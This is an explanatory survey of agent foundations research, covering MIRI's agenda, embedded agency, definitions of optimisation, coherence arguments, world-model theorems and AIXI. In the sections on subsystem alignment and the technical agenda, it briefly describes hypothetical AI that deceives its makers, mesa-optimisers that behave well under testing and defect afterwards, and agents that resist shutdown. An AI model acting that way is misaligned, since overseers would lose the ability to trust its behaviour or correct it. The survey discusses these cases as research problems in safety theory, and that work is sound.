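# Agent foundations: its open problems, its methods, and the case for independent and wandering researchers

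## What agent foundations is and how it began

Agent foundations is a small research field, part mathematics and part philosophy, that tries to say precisely what an agent is, how an agent could reason and choose well within a world it is part of, and what would make such an agent safe to build or trust. The field developed among people who worry about advanced artificial intelligence, and one of its questions comes from that worry. If engineers have trained a large machine-learning system and can read every number inside it, how could they tell whether it contains something that pursues a goal?

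In *My research agenda in agent foundations*, Alex Altair (2023) lists this among the problems he works on as an independent researcher, and notes that an answer could help with safety evaluations of real systems. No general answer exists. A test for goals needs a definition of "pursuing a goal" that applies to an array of numbers as well as to a dog, and the field has not agreed on one, so reading the numbers doesn't settle the matter. Altair hopes for a definition good enough to deduce things from, comparable to what Newton's *Principia* provided for moving bodies or what the theory of computation provided for the idea of a mechanical procedure.

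### The basic notions

Researchers in agent foundations usually use the word "agent" to mean a system whose actions can be understood as directed at goals. Altair's rough version adds some kind of model of the world and some kind of boundary with inputs and outputs. The exact definition is one of the field's open problems. Writers on artificial intelligence often use the word more loosely. Poole and Mackworth, in a textbook definition that Willison (2025) quotes, count anything that acts in an environment, from worms and thermostats to companies and countries. A related notion is *optimisation*, which means steering a system's state into a small set of outcomes out of many possible ones. Altair keeps a list of examples for testing definitions, and some are hard to classify. A ball rolling down a hill, for instance, ends up in a small set of places, yet few people would say that it is trying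 to get there.

The standard tool for representing goals is the *utility function*, which gives each outcome a number, with higher numbers for preferred outcomes. For example, the makers of an automated delivery van might score arriving on time at 10, arriving late at 6 and getting stuck in a flood at 0. The van can take a short road, which floods on three days in ten, or a long road, which never floods but always makes it late. The *expected utility* of an action is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The short road has an expected utility of 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7 and the long road has 6, so a van that maximises expected utility takes the short road.

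The three-in-ten chance of a flood is part of the van's *prior*, the probabilities a reasoner assigns to hypotheses before it sees the evidence. *Bayesian updating* is the rule for revising them. Suppose the van's camera shows dark clouds, which appear on 80% of flood days and 20% of dry days. The rule multiplies each hypothesis's prior by the probability of the evidence under that hypothesis, then rescales the results so that they add up to one. Flood gets 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 and no flood gets 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14, so the new probability of a flood is 0.24/0.38, or about 63%. The short road is now worth only about 3.7, so the van goes the long way round.

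*Formal proof* comes from logic. A formal proof is a finite sequence of statements, each of which is either an axiom or follows from earlier statements by a fixed rule, so a machine can check it. Proof is attractive because it covers cases nobody has looked at. For example, if m = 2a and n = 2b for integers a and b, then m + n = 2(a + b), so the sum of any two even numbers is even, including pairs too large to write down.

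*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) gives an example of how little testing can do compared with proof. Someone wants a program that prints only the digit 1, forever, and a single 0 would be a catastrophe. She can't understand the code, so she runs the program and watches. Of all the programs of length L that eventually print a 0, one takes the longest to do so, and she would have to watch a program of that length for even longer to be certain it never will. This waiting time is a version of the Busy Beaver function, which grows with L faster than any function a computer could calculate. Averaging over programs doesn't help. Even if every other program were an easy case, the average would be the Busy Beaver number divided by the number of programs, which grows only exponentially, so the average would still grow faster than any function a computer could calculate. The argument concerns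 certainty about arbitrary programs and is not evidence that ordinary software behaves this way. No single method of proof can settle the question for every program either, but a designer needs a proof only for the program she builds, which is a much smaller demand.

### What the researchers are after

Altair separates three aims among people who share this vocabulary. Some researchers ask what an ideal agent should do, for instance when it plays a game against an exact copy of itself and knows that the copy will make the same move. Others try to characterise which systems are agents, which includes the question about the trained system. Still others study how to design agents that are limited or safe in principle. One of their test problems is to write down preferences that lead an agent to shut down when someone presses a button, without giving the agent a reason to press the button or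 to stop people from pressing it.

Progress on one aim does not necessarily help with another. Researchers with a complete theory of ideal choice would still not know whether a given neural network comes close to the ideal, and a perfect detector of agents would not show them how to build a harmless one. Much of the disagreement about whether the field has achieved anything arises because people have different aims in mind.

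### The turn to mathematics

The field began at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit called the Singularity Institute until early 2013. Alongside its research, it had run a yearly public conference and courses in rational thinking. In its strategy statement that April, MIRI (2013) said it had given up the courses and handed over most of the conference, and would now focus on the mathematics of "Friendly AI", meaning an AI that stays humane as it keeps improving itself. Its executive director, Luke Muehlhauser, told supporters in *Greetings from The Executive Director* that this had been the goal for roughly a decade.

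The statement divided the open questions into "philosophy problems", which people are too confused about to state crisply, and "math problems", which they can state. One philosophy problem was how to extrapolate human values. One math problem was the Löbian obstacle, a difficulty arising from Löb's theorem when a system tries to prove that its modified successor will reason soundly. MIRI hoped to turn all the philosophy problems into math problems in time, and cited precedents such as Shannon's theory of information and von Neumann and Morgenstern's account of rational preference.

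MIRI's reasons for starting with the mathematics were mostly practical. Good philosophical work on these questions was hard to buy, while a mathematician could pick up a well-stated problem and enjoy it without sharing MIRI's beliefs about the future. Within hours of MIRI posting a draft of its first result, the Fields Medalist Timothy Gowers commented on it. A participant in a conversation about strategy that October gave two other reasons, according to notes published by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (2013): no one else would start on the technical work, and some insights about strategy would come only from doing it. These reasons don't show that the problems easiest to state mattered most for safety, and critics have raised this objection ever since.

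Researchers worked in small workshops. Four people met in November 2012 and produced a logic with probabilities that partly evades Tarski's theorem, which says that a sufficiently rich formal language cannot define its own truth. Twelve people attended the next workshop. MIRI planned more, usually with four to eight participants, at a cost of about 5,000 dollars per workshop. MIRI's *2013 in Review* reports 227 serious applications for workshops between June and December 2013. MIRI judged 60 of the applicants promising, and 23 of those attended a workshop that year. About half of the 23 were people MIRI had barely known before.

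### The technical agenda

A systematic list of problems followed in December 2014, when MIRI announced a research agenda and six supporting papers in *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014). In the main document, *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (2014), Soares and Fallenstein ask how to build an agent that reliably pursues its goals, how to specify goals worth pursuing, and how to make sure the agent cooperates while its makers correct their mistakes. Most of the questions they thought could be worked on immediately concern reliability.

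They chose problems that met four criteria. A problem had to be concrete enough to work on immediately. It had to lie outside crowded research areas, so they left out program verification even though they called it crucial. A solution had to help with building safe systems in particular, rather than powerful ones in general. And the problem had to be one that people could not safely hand to an AI, since a machine with a motive to deceive its makers could not be trusted to help remove that motive.

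Their model of success is computer chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no mere machine could play the game, because in chess, unlike algebra, no move follows of necessity from the position. Shannon's paper of 1950 described an ideal player that searches the tree of possible moves and replies. No computer can search the whole tree, so this was no practical program. It did say what practical programs approximate, and without it, Soares and Fallenstein argue, nobody could have justified confidence in a rule of thumb for chess. They wanted the equivalent for intelligence in general, under four headings:

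- Realistic world-models: how an agent can learn about, and pursue goals in, a world that contains it and runs it.
- Decision theory: what it means to call an action the best available when a deterministic agent will in fact take only one.
- Logical uncertainty: how to reason well about facts that already follow from what one knows. Someone may know exactly how a complicated contraption of chutes and levers works and still not know where the ball will come out.
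- Vingean reflection: how to trust an agent smarter than oneself, whose actions one therefore can't work out in advance. The name comes from the novelist Vernor Vinge.

The agenda has separate sections on corrigibility, an agent's disposition to let its makers correct it or shut it down, and on learning human values.

The field got its name later. In July 2016 MIRI opened a second line of research, closer to existing machine learning, and planned to split its time about evenly between the two (*New paper*, 2016). It renamed the older agenda "Agent Foundations" to distinguish them.

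### Alexei and Emmy

In 2018, Demski and Garrabrant, both then at MIRI, recast the agenda as a single puzzle in work first published on the internet forum LessWrong. They describe Alexei, who is playing a video game that he sees only through the screen and affects only through the controller. He can hold the whole game in his head, along with every other game it might be, and he never has to think about himself, because he isn't in the game. The classical picture of rational choice suits Alexei. Its most complete mathematical form is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's idealised agent, which considers every computable environment and picks the action with the highest expected reward. AIXI is not computable, so it could not exist in any of the environments it considers.

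Emmy lives in the world she is trying to change. She has no fixed screen or controller, she is smaller than her world and can't store an accurate model of it, she can alter herself, and she is made of the same stuff as everything around her. Each of these facts undermines part of the van example. Updating starts from a list of hypotheses that should include a true one, but Emmy can't hold even one complete hypothesis in her mind. Expected utility compares actions, but Emmy's choice of action is itself a fact about the world, and she will take only one. Soares and Fallenstein had already used a real example of a process that wasn't confined by the boundary its designers assumed. In 2002 Bird and Layzell described an evolutionary search program they had set up to design an oscillator. It turned tracks on the circuit board into a makeshift radio and amplified signals from nearby computers.

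Demski and Garrabrant sort the resulting problems into four groups. *Decision theory* is about how to choose without a clear function from actions to outcomes. *Embedded world-models* is about models small enough to fit inside the world they describe. *Robust delegation* is about how an agent can make a smarter successor that stays loyal to it. *Subsystem alignment*, the main addition to the earlier agenda, is about how to keep an agent's parts from working against it.

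Such parts can arise by accident. Machine-learning engineers mostly run a search for a solution instead of writing one themselves. If the search is powerful and the problem complex, the search may find something that is itself an optimiser (a *mesa-optimiser*), with an aim that only correlated with the searcher's aim during the search. A process that selects for good pizza might find something whose aim is to knead dough. Evolution selected for reproduction and produced people, who want many other things and sometimes use contraception. A mesa-optimiser that understood its situation could behave well during the search and stop afterwards, so the tester watching for zeros could miss the problem.

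*Embedded Agency* describes itself as largely a refactoring of the 2014 agenda, but it changes the justification. It argues that the basic concepts of agency are wrong, and that engineers who build powerful systems with wrong concepts will be in a bad position. It does not predict that some future AI will fail because it is "bad at counterfactuals". Its claim is more modest than a promise to prevent particular failures, but harder to check, since no single accident would count clearly for or against it. The framing has lasted, and *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) sets out to prove some of the failures that people commonly ascribe to AIXI as a model of an embedded agent.

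### A narrow and a broad sense

The name now has two meanings. In the narrow sense, agent foundations is MIRI's programme on logical uncertainty, decision theory and reasoning about successors, which expanded in 2018 to include subsystem alignment. In the broad sense, common since about 2023, it covers any conceptual or mathematical work on what agency is. The *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, an annual survey, uses the broad sense and includes abstractions and concepts among the field's subjects. Altair clearly belongs to the field, but he leaves decision theory and game theory out of his own agenda because MIRI has already studied them at length and they don't much interest him.

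LessWrong's *Agent Foundations* page uses the label broadly. It lists proofs about self-trusting agents, learning theory, measures of optimisation, work on AIXI, and conferences at Carnegie Mellon University in 2025 and 2026. It also lists a post about customer-service chatbots, so it is not a reliable definition of the field. Culture may be part of what holds the broad field together. Cole Wyeth (2026), in *We are confused about agency*, suggests that saying the sentence in his title signals membership in the circle that formed around MIRI, which has since closed its own agent foundations team. People usually offer the sentence as a reason to delay AI until the mathematics is further along, and Wyeth is not sure that it is true.

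Demski and Garrabrant's four groups still cover the problems fairly well, with some gaps. Embedded world-models covers how an agent can reason about a world that contains it, including logical uncertainty. Decision theory covers how an agent should choose when others can predict its choice. Robust delegation covers both trust in successors and the acceptance of correction. The question of what makes a system an agent has no group of its own, though subsystem alignment depends on it, since nobody can rule out a hidden optimiser without knowing what would count as one. The remaining problem, whether different minds form the same concepts, falls under both world-models and delegation. Soares and Fallenstein asked how an agent with a goal stated in terms of diamonds could identify diamonds in a world-model that might be built on quite different physics. This is a problem about world-models, and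 it becomes one about delegation when the model belongs to a successor and the goal is ours.

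## What makes a system an agent

Two main accounts explain what it means to call something an agent. In the first, agency is a property of the system itself. An agent has certain parts that work together in a certain way, whether or not anyone is observing it. In the second, agency is a stance that an observer takes to predict the system. The philosopher Daniel Dennett developed this view and called the stance the *intentional stance*. Someone playing against a chess computer predicts its moves better by assuming that it wants to win than by calculating the currents in its circuits. Dennett held that having beliefs and desires consists only in being predictable in this way.

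These accounts imply different ways of detecting an agent. If agency is a property, researchers have to look inside the system and know which parts to look for. If it is a stance, they can work from behaviour alone, but the answer will depend partly on what they already know.

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, proposed that the intentional stance is justified when stating what a mind wants and how capable it is shortens the total description of events. Suppose an observer records 100 left-or-right turns by a delivery van, using one bit per turn. Naming the van's destination might take 30 bits, and listing the turns that don't fit might take another 20, for a total of 50 bits instead of 100. A tram also reaches its terminus reliably, but a map of the rails predicts its route just as well, so the description doesn't need a goal. Yudkowsky accepts that this makes the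 test relative to the observer. A powerful enough mind could predict people the way an engineer predicts a machine, without using the intentional stance.

The essay *A phylogeny of agents* applies this relativity to a company run entirely by AI systems. An observer could describe the company as a market, as a system that predicts its surroundings, or as a single utility maximiser. The company could be aligned under one description and misaligned under another, which is a problem for any safety test meant to give a single verdict.

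### Defining optimisation

Optimisation looks easier to define than agency, and an account of it needn't assume a mind. Yudkowsky's measure starts from an ordering of outcomes from worst to best and asks how small a target the process hit:

optimisation power = −log₂ (number of outcomes at least as good as the one reached ÷ number of possible outcomes)

If a van takes the best of 1,024 possible routes, the share of routes at least that good is 1 in 1,024, and the optimisation power is 10 bits. The second-best route gives 9 bits, because two routes are at least that good. When outcomes are not equally likely, *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (MacDermott, 2023) replaces the share with the probability of doing at least this well by default, for example if the agent did nothing.

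The score then depends heavily on the default distribution. Getting a taco is easier in Berkeley than in a desert, and a commenter on MacDermott's post argued that working out the right default is most of the original problem. The same commenter imagined two buttons, one that brings about the best possible world and one that delivers a taco. Pressing the first earns far more bits, although it takes no more skill.

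The measure also ignores how much better one outcome is than another. The second-best of three outcomes gets about 0.58 bits whether it is nearly as good as the best or barely better than the worst. Utilities could supply the missing information, but they have no natural zero or unit. Since u and 3u + 5 describe the same preferences, a good measure should give the same result for both. MacDermott tried measuring utility from the worst outcome. This solves the problem of scale, but the result depends on how bad the worst outcome is, even if it has no chance of happening.

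A high score is also not always evidence of an optimiser. A reader of Yudkowsky's essay pointed out that if any optimiser that might be present would achieve at least 100 bits, a 10-bit outcome is evidence that there isn't one, even though chance alone does that well only once in 1,024 tries.

Alex Flint's *The ground of optimization* (2020) defines an optimising system without referring to preferences. Such a system tends to move from any of a broad set of starting configurations, the *basin of attraction*, to a much smaller set of target configurations, and keeps doing so when something disturbs it. One of Flint's examples is a short program that finds the square root of two by repeatedly improving a guess. If someone overwrites the guess while the program is running, the program still ends at 1.41421. Most programs would crash or give a wrong answer after such interference. A satellite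 is not an optimising system, because it has no tendency to return to its old orbit if something pushes it into a new one.

Altair's test cases, which include a ball on a hill and a bottle cap, show what each definition gets right.

Suppose a ball rolls downhill and settles in the lowest of 1,024 equal patches of ground. If lower counts as better, it scores 10 bits of optimisation. We can predict where the ball ends up perfectly well from gravity, so Yudkowsky's test gives no reason to say that the ball wants anything. Flint counts the ball and its valley as a weak optimising system. The ball reaches the bottom from anywhere in the valley, even after a push, but not if someone puts up a barrier or reshapes the ball into a cube. A robot with the goal of getting the ball to the bottom could lift it over the barrier.

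The researcher Daniel Filan used a bottle cap as an objection to definitions of optimisation. Suppose that without the cap the water could spread through twice the volume of the bottle. If staying inside counts as better, each molecule that does so adds one bit to the cap's score, which becomes absurdly high. Flint's definition excludes the cap because the water starts in the target set and merely stays there, and a molecule placed outside doesn't go back in.

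An ideal gas at equilibrium scores almost no bits, because nearly all its possible arrangements are evenly spread. The exact arrangement of its molecules is very improbable, and would score highly if someone declared it the goal. Yudkowsky addresses this kind of case with the example of 30 coin flips. Any particular sequence has a 1 in 2³⁰ chance, but saying that a mind wanted that sequence takes 30 bits, so it doesn't shorten the description. Flint instead rejects the gas because its target set is almost as large as its basin.

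Evolution scores very highly as an optimiser when outcomes are ranked by reproductive success, because a working eye is an enormously improbable arrangement of matter. Flint also treats life on Earth as an optimising system, but its target set is hard to specify because organisms change their surroundings and so change what counts as well adapted.

People easily meet both definitions. For example, if someone removes a wall from a half-built house overnight, the builders will put it back. But Filan asked whether the liver of a person trying to make money is also an optimiser, since the person would fail without it. Flint thinks this question has no answer, just as there is no answer to whether the planet or the star does the orbiting. His definition can therefore show that a system contains optimisation without showing where the agent is, which an engineer with a trained network would want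 to know.

One clue from Flint is that a microscopic change to a robot's memory can give it a new destination for the ball, which it will pursue just as robustly, while no tiny change does this to a ball in a valley. Another suggestion, from the discussion of MacDermott's post, is that agents have to choose between gambles. Suppose an agent ranks five outcomes from A, the worst, to E, the best, and must choose between two gambles. The first gives a 30% chance of B and a 70% chance of D, and the second gives a 40% chance of A and a 60% chance of E. The ranking alone doesn't determine which is better. If the outcomes are equally spaced in value, the gambles are worth the same, but raising the value of E alone would make the second better. Evolution never has to make such a choice, since it produces mutations and some of the organisms die. On this view, an agent needs numerical values for outcomes,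 and the coherence argument is the standard reason to think that a capable agent will behave as if it had them.

### The coherence argument

The argument runs as follows:

1. An agent that strictly prefers one option to another will pay a little to swap.
2. If the agent's preferences violate certain axioms, a clever trader can offer it a series of swaps that it accepts one by one and that leaves it worse off by its own standards.
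3. A sufficiently capable agent doesn't let this happen.
4. So the preferences of a sufficiently capable agent satisfy the axioms.
5. By a theorem of von Neumann and Morgenstern, an agent whose preferences satisfy the axioms chooses as if it were maximising the expected value of some utility function.

There are four axioms. *Completeness* requires the agent to prefer one of any two options or be indifferent between them. *Transitivity* requires that if it prefers A to B and B to C, it also prefers A to C. *Independence* requires that its preference between A and B stay the same when each is mixed with the same chance of C. *Continuity* requires that if B ranks between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.

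The simplest example of a *money pump* exploits preferences that violate transitivity. A traveller with a ticket to Athens and 100 dollars prefers Berlin to Athens, Cairo to Berlin, and Athens to Cairo, and will pay a dollar for each improvement. A trader sells her Berlin for Athens, then Cairo for Berlin, then Athens for Cairo, charging a dollar each time. She again holds a ticket to Athens, but has 97 dollars. After 33 rounds she has one dollar and the ticket she started with. No utility function could represent her preferences, since it would have to assign Athens a higher number than itself.

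The argument has gaps even here. A traveller who foresaw the whole series of swaps could refuse the first one, so the argument's defenders have to assume something about how agents plan ahead. An agent with circular preferences also loses nothing if nobody exploits them.

A deeper objection is that the conclusion may be empty. For any agent, we can define a utility function that assigns 1 to every history of the world in which the agent acts exactly as it is disposed to act, and 0 to every other history. The agent maximises this function perfectly. The same construction works for a rock, and for the traveller, whose function rewards her for paying to go round in circles. A commenter on MacDermott's post called this "a sort of panagentism".

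One reply is to restrict what the utility function can depend on. If it depends only on the final ticket and the money left, the traveller's losses are real and the argument has force. But this restriction is an assumption about what the agent cares about, and it doesn't follow from the theorem. Another reply is to require that the utility function be much simpler than the behaviour it explains. This rules out a function that lists everything the agent does, but allows "get to Athens cheaply". The requirement is reasonable, but it is Yudkowsky's test for the intentional stance again. The evidence for agency is then that a short description succeeds, and the coherence argument adds little to it.

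Other critics reject completeness. Suppose another traveller has no preference between a ticket to Athens and a ticket to Cairo. If he were indifferent, adding a 10 dollar bonus to the Athens ticket would make him prefer it. He may find that it doesn't, because the two cities are good in ways he can't weigh against each other. His preferences then have a gap, which can lose him money. If he starts with the Athens ticket and the 10 dollars, he may swap both for the Cairo ticket, and then swap that for the Athens ticket alone. He ends up 10 dollars poorer, though he had no reason to refuse either swap.

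He can protect himself by refusing any option worse than one he has already given up. Once he has given up Athens plus 10 dollars, he refuses plain Athens and keeps Cairo. He can't be exploited in this way, yet his preferences are still incomplete, so the step from premise 3 to completeness fails. Defenders answer that this rule makes him act from then on as though he preferred Cairo to Athens, and that an observer might not be able to tell him from someone with complete preferences.

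Defenders also point out that gaps in an agent's preferences can leave it worse off. Suppose an agent cares about two things it can't compare, and accepts a change only if neither gets worse. It will receive one of two offers with equal probability. One adds 10 to the first thing and takes 1 from the second, and the other does the reverse. The agent would refuse either offer when it came, but if it could commit in advance to accepting whichever arrived, it would gain 4.5 on average in both. An agent that makes enough commitments like this starts to trade the two things at a fixed rate, as if its preferences were complete. A capable agent therefore has a motive to fill its gaps, if it can make binding commitments. This doesn't show that training will produce such an agent, and some researchers hope to keep certain gaps open so that an AI won't resist shutdown.

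### What success requires an agent to know

The coherence argument concerns preferences, and fitting preferences to behaviour reveals little about what a system has learned. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) points out that one may be able to assign a utility function and a set of beliefs even to a system that acts at random. Other researchers drop the axioms of rationality, assume that the agent is good at something, and ask what it must know.

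The oldest result of this kind is the *good regulator theorem*, which Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published in 1970 under the title *Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system*. Their regulator responds to the state of a system to make the outcome as predictable as possible, meaning that it minimises the outcome's entropy. The theorem proves less than its title claims. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) explains that it establishes only that some optimal regulator responds to each state with one fixed action. Conant and Ashby interpret this rule from states to actions as a model. But if the same action works in every state, the rule is constant and carries no information about the system.

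Richens and Everitt, both at Google DeepMind, proved that an agent's decisions can reveal the causal structure of its environment. They describe the environment as a network of variables in which arrows run from causes to effects. The agent sees some of the variables and makes one decision, which affects its utility but not the environment. They make local changes to the environment, such as forcing a variable to take some value, tell the agent about each change, and observe its decision. They assume the agent decides optimally after every such change and every random mixture of them. For almost all decision tasks in which the best decision depends on the environment, these decisions are enough to reconstruct the whole network of causes that lead to the agent's utility, including variables it never observes.

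The proof works by varying a mixture until the agent changes its decision. For example, a doctor flags a patient as high-risk whenever the probability of disease exceeds one half. An experimenter tells her that a fraction q of the patients has been given the disease and the rest are untouched. If the natural rate is p, the overall probability is q + (1 − q)p. If she starts flagging patients when q passes 0.375, then 0.375 + 0.625p = 0.5, so p is 0.2, and the experimenter has learned the natural rate from her decisions alone. Repeating the procedure after forcing everyone to smoke would show how smoking affects the rate. If the agent is only nearly optimal, the reconstruction is approximate and can miss weak causal links.

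The theorem assumes an agent that can cope with every local change to every variable, which few real agents could do. It also leaves out tasks where the decision changes the environment, which include most of what people would call action. Richens and Everitt expect that their proof could cover such tasks.

Richens and colleagues let the agent act, and vary its goals instead of its environment. The environment has finitely many states, all of which the agent can see and reach, and fixed probabilities for what happens after each action. A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, such as "reach the depot, then load the van", or a choice between several sequences. Its *depth* n is the number of sub-goals in the longest sequence. For every goal up to depth n, the agent must succeed with at least 1 − δ times the best possible probability. The authors show that anyone who can query the agent's policy,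 meaning its rule for choosing actions, can estimate each transition probability P with an error of at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For P = 0.3, δ = 0.1 and n = 101, the error is at most about 0.07. At a depth of 10,001 it is below 0.01.

The method is to offer the agent a choice of bets. In the van example, the short road floods with probability 0.3. The agent's goal is to drive the road ten times and meet either at most k floods or more than k, and its first action commits it to one of these outcomes. The probability of at most two floods is 38%, so for k = 2 a good agent bets on more than two. The probability of at most three is 65%, so for k = 3 it bets on at most three. This switch shows that the median number of floods is three, which puts the chance of a flood near 3 in 10. More trips give a more precise estimate.

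An agent that cares only about the immediate result of its next action doesn't need this knowledge. The paper proves that nobody could recover the probabilities from even an optimal agent of that kind. The paper also reports tests on agents that broke the theorem's assumptions, in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. These agents failed completely at some goals, but the average error of the recovered model still fell as they learned to handle deeper goals.

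*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes two of the restrictions by extending the theorem to agents that choose at random and to environments that the agent sees only in part. For randomising agents, the result requires δ to be below one half. The paper also shows that the agent needs to handle only goals that combine two sequences of sub-goals, a much smaller class than the original theorem assumed.

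"World model" has a narrow meaning in these results. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that researchers use the term for anything from video generators to learned simulators. Richens and colleagues mean a set of approximately correct transition probabilities, and they show that the policy contains enough information to work them out. They note that this doesn't prove the agent uses the model, for example to plan. A table that listed the right action for every history and goal would satisfy the theorem as well as a planner would. The experimenter also supplies the goals, so we can't learn from the theorem what a system would pursue if left to itself.

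### The agent structure problem

The giant table is the central difficulty in the *agent structure problem*, the question of whether a system that behaves like an agent must also be built like one inside. Scott Garrabrant posed the question in 2019, and John Wentworth later offered a bounty for progress on it. One reason the question matters is safety. *Behavior versus structure*, a page on the wiki of the research group Dovetail, explains that good behaviour on the inputs people have tried may not continue on others, whereas an agent's internal structure would make agent-like behaviour general.

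*Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* (Altair, 2024) takes as a working hypothesis that agent structure has three parts: a model of the world that improves with observation, a planning module that uses the model to predict the results of possible actions, and a representation of values that is used to select among those results. Altair then imagines running every possible policy in a wide range of environments and discarding those that perform badly. The range has to be wide because if every environment were a maze without loops, a policy that kept one hand on the wall would always succeed, and we would learn nothing interesting about agency from its success.

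Tables would pass this filter, so Altair adds a limit on the length of a policy's description. A table needs a row for every sequence of observations. With two possible observations per step, it needs over a million rows after 20 steps, and the number doubles with each additional step. A short policy that performs as well must have compressed the table somehow, and Altair hopes that the agent structure lies in this compression. Altair wants a theorem that gives the least agent structure a policy could have, based on its length, running time and performance. This minimum should approach 100% as the policy runs for longer, its performance approaches the ideal, and the length limit tightens towards the length of a true agent.

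Altair doesn't yet call this a conjecture, because he has not defined "amount of agent structure". It could also be false, since some short policies might perform perfectly with no agent structure. He says a proof of that would be equally exciting. His setting also keeps the policy separate from its environment, so even a complete proof of his idea would apply better to agents like Alexei, who plays his video game from outside, than to agents like Emmy, who is part of her world.

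A solution would first need a definition of structure that scores a look-up table near zero and a planner high, and that applies to the numbers inside a trained network. It would also need a theorem whose conditions real training processes meet. Engineers would then need a way to compute the score. *Defining optimization*, another page on Dovetail's wiki, warns that a definition could settle what counts as optimisation without letting anyone detect it in practice.

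Recent work has mostly addressed smaller parts of the problem. In *Work with me on agent foundations* (2024), Altair proposed adapting a theorem from control engineering, Wonham's internal model principle, to show that a controller which works approximately must contain an approximate model. Alfred Harwood, who had been on Altair's team, published a generalisation of the good regulator theorem in January 2025, and Cifuentes did his work on world models at Dovetail. LessWrong's page on the *agent structure problem* lists a March 2026 post titled *LLMs as Giant Lookup-Tables of Shallow Circuits*, so people now raise the worry about lookup tables for language models too. Dovetail's *Agent structure problem* calls the main claim a "pre-formal conjecture", meaning that it is not yet stated precisely enough to prove or refute.

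## How an agent can reason about a world that contains it

AIXI, which Hutter proposed in 2000, is an idealized agent that exists outside its world. At each step t it takes an action aₜ and receives a percept eₜ, made up of an observation and a numerical reward rₜ. It considers the programs that could be producing its percepts, discards any that get a percept wrong, and gives each remaining program a weight of 2^(−L), where L is the program's length in bits. A 10-bit program therefore gets eight times the weight of a 13-bit one.

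With m as the last step, AIXI chooses

aₜ = arg max(aₜ) ∑(eₜ) … max(aₘ) ∑(eₘ) [rₜ + … + rₘ] · ξ(e₁…eₘ ‖ a₁…aₘ)

where ξ(e₁…eₘ ‖ a₁…aₘ) = ∑ 2^(−length of p), over all programs p that output e₁…eₘ when given the actions a₁…aₘ.

The second line is the prior, a weighted mixture of all the programs. The first line is the plan, in which AIXI adds up the rewards in each possible future, weights each total by the mixture, and assumes that it will take the best available action at every later step. "Arg max" means the action with the largest result.

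### What goes wrong inside the world

AIXI considers only worlds that a program can compute, but no program can compute AIXI itself. Calculating its weights requires determining which programs run forever without producing the next percept, and no program can do that in general. AIXI therefore cannot consider a world that contains itself or a second AIXI, so if two of them played a game, neither could represent its opponent.

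A second failure concerns damage to AIXI itself. Every program on the list takes AIXI's actions as given and returns percepts, so none can describe a world in which someone rewires AIXI to choose differently. The closest AIXI can come is a world in which its actions no longer have any effect. It also can't learn much about this danger from experience, because an agent that is still running has only seen histories in which nothing destroyed it.

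The third failure is the loss of *realisability*, the assumption that the true environment is among the hypotheses the reasoner considers. This assumption makes the mixture a good predictor. If the true environment has weight w, the mixture gives every history at least w times the probability that the true environment gives it. Taking logarithms shows that AIXI's total surprise exceeds that of a predictor that knew the true environment from the start by at most log₂(1/w) bits. For a weight of 2^(−20), the excess is at most 20 bits however long AIXI runs, so large mistakes must eventually stop. If the true environment has weight zero, the bound is infinite and no longer limits AIXI's surprise.

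A reasoner that never considers the true hypothesis can become nearly certain of a false one. Suppose a coin is fair, but the reasoner considers only two hypotheses, that it lands heads 30% of the time and that it lands heads 70% of the time, and starts out thinking them equally likely. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of 70% by 7/3, and each tail divides them by the same amount. When heads lead by ten, which is not unusual in 100 tosses, the odds are about 4,800 to 1 in favour of 70%. Eventually tails will lead by ten, and the reasoner will be just as sure of 30%. However many times the coin is tossed, the reasoner will keep switching between the two.

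One obvious repair is to stop treating actions as outside inputs. Wyeth and Hutter study a version called joint AIXI, which uses a single distribution over the whole history, including actions, as if one program had produced all of it. This is worth wanting because ordinary AIXI assumes that its own policy is independent of the environment, so it misses cases where the environment contains agents that run similar policies. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) calls ordinary AIXI "decoupled" for this reason.

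Wyeth and Hutter studied joint AIXI in a very simple environment, where each percept repeats the last action. They proved that for some sequence of actions, the probability joint AIXI gives to the correct percepts shrinks to zero as the history grows. Ordinary AIXI keeps this probability above a fixed positive number, because "copy the last action" is a program on its list. The failure depends on the probabilities in the joint distribution adding up to less than one, which happens because some programs stop producing output. Rescaling the probabilities at every step to add up to one makes joint AIXI's predictions converge to the truth in every deterministic environment. Whether the same holds in random environments is an open problem, and Wyeth and Hutter doubt that it does.

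In these theorems, an adversary picks the actions. The bad sequence of actions can't be computable, and joint AIXI might never produce it if it chose its own actions, so nobody knows whether the agent would behave well in practice. In 2012, Orseau and Ring went much further and proposed an agent that is only a collection of bits on the tape of the machine that computes its universe. Wyeth and Hutter accept that this seems to capture every problem of embeddedness, but they aren't convinced it is a useful theory of intelligence because it assumes so little.

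### Uncertainty about what already follows

An agent smaller than its world also faces *logical uncertainty*. It may know which program a computer is running and still not know which distant digit of pi the program will print. The agent can reduce this uncertainty by thinking, without new evidence.

The laws of probability don't allow a reasoner to be uncertain about a mathematical claim it hasn't yet worked out. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues illustrate this in *Logical Induction* (2016) with the claim that the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7. If the claim is true, it follows from arithmetic alone, so "1 + 1 = 2" implies it. Probability theory requires that whenever A implies B, B is at least as probable as A, so a perfectly consistent reasoner must be as sure of the digit as it is that 1 + 1 = 2. If the claim is false, the reasoner must be equally sure that it is false. Only a reasoner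 that has already calculated every digit can obey these rules. Writers on probability have recognised this problem since at least I. J. Good in 1950.

Even if a reasoner ignores an implication until somebody proves it, it still has to decide what to believe in the meantime. Garrabrant and colleagues use a market to determine those beliefs.

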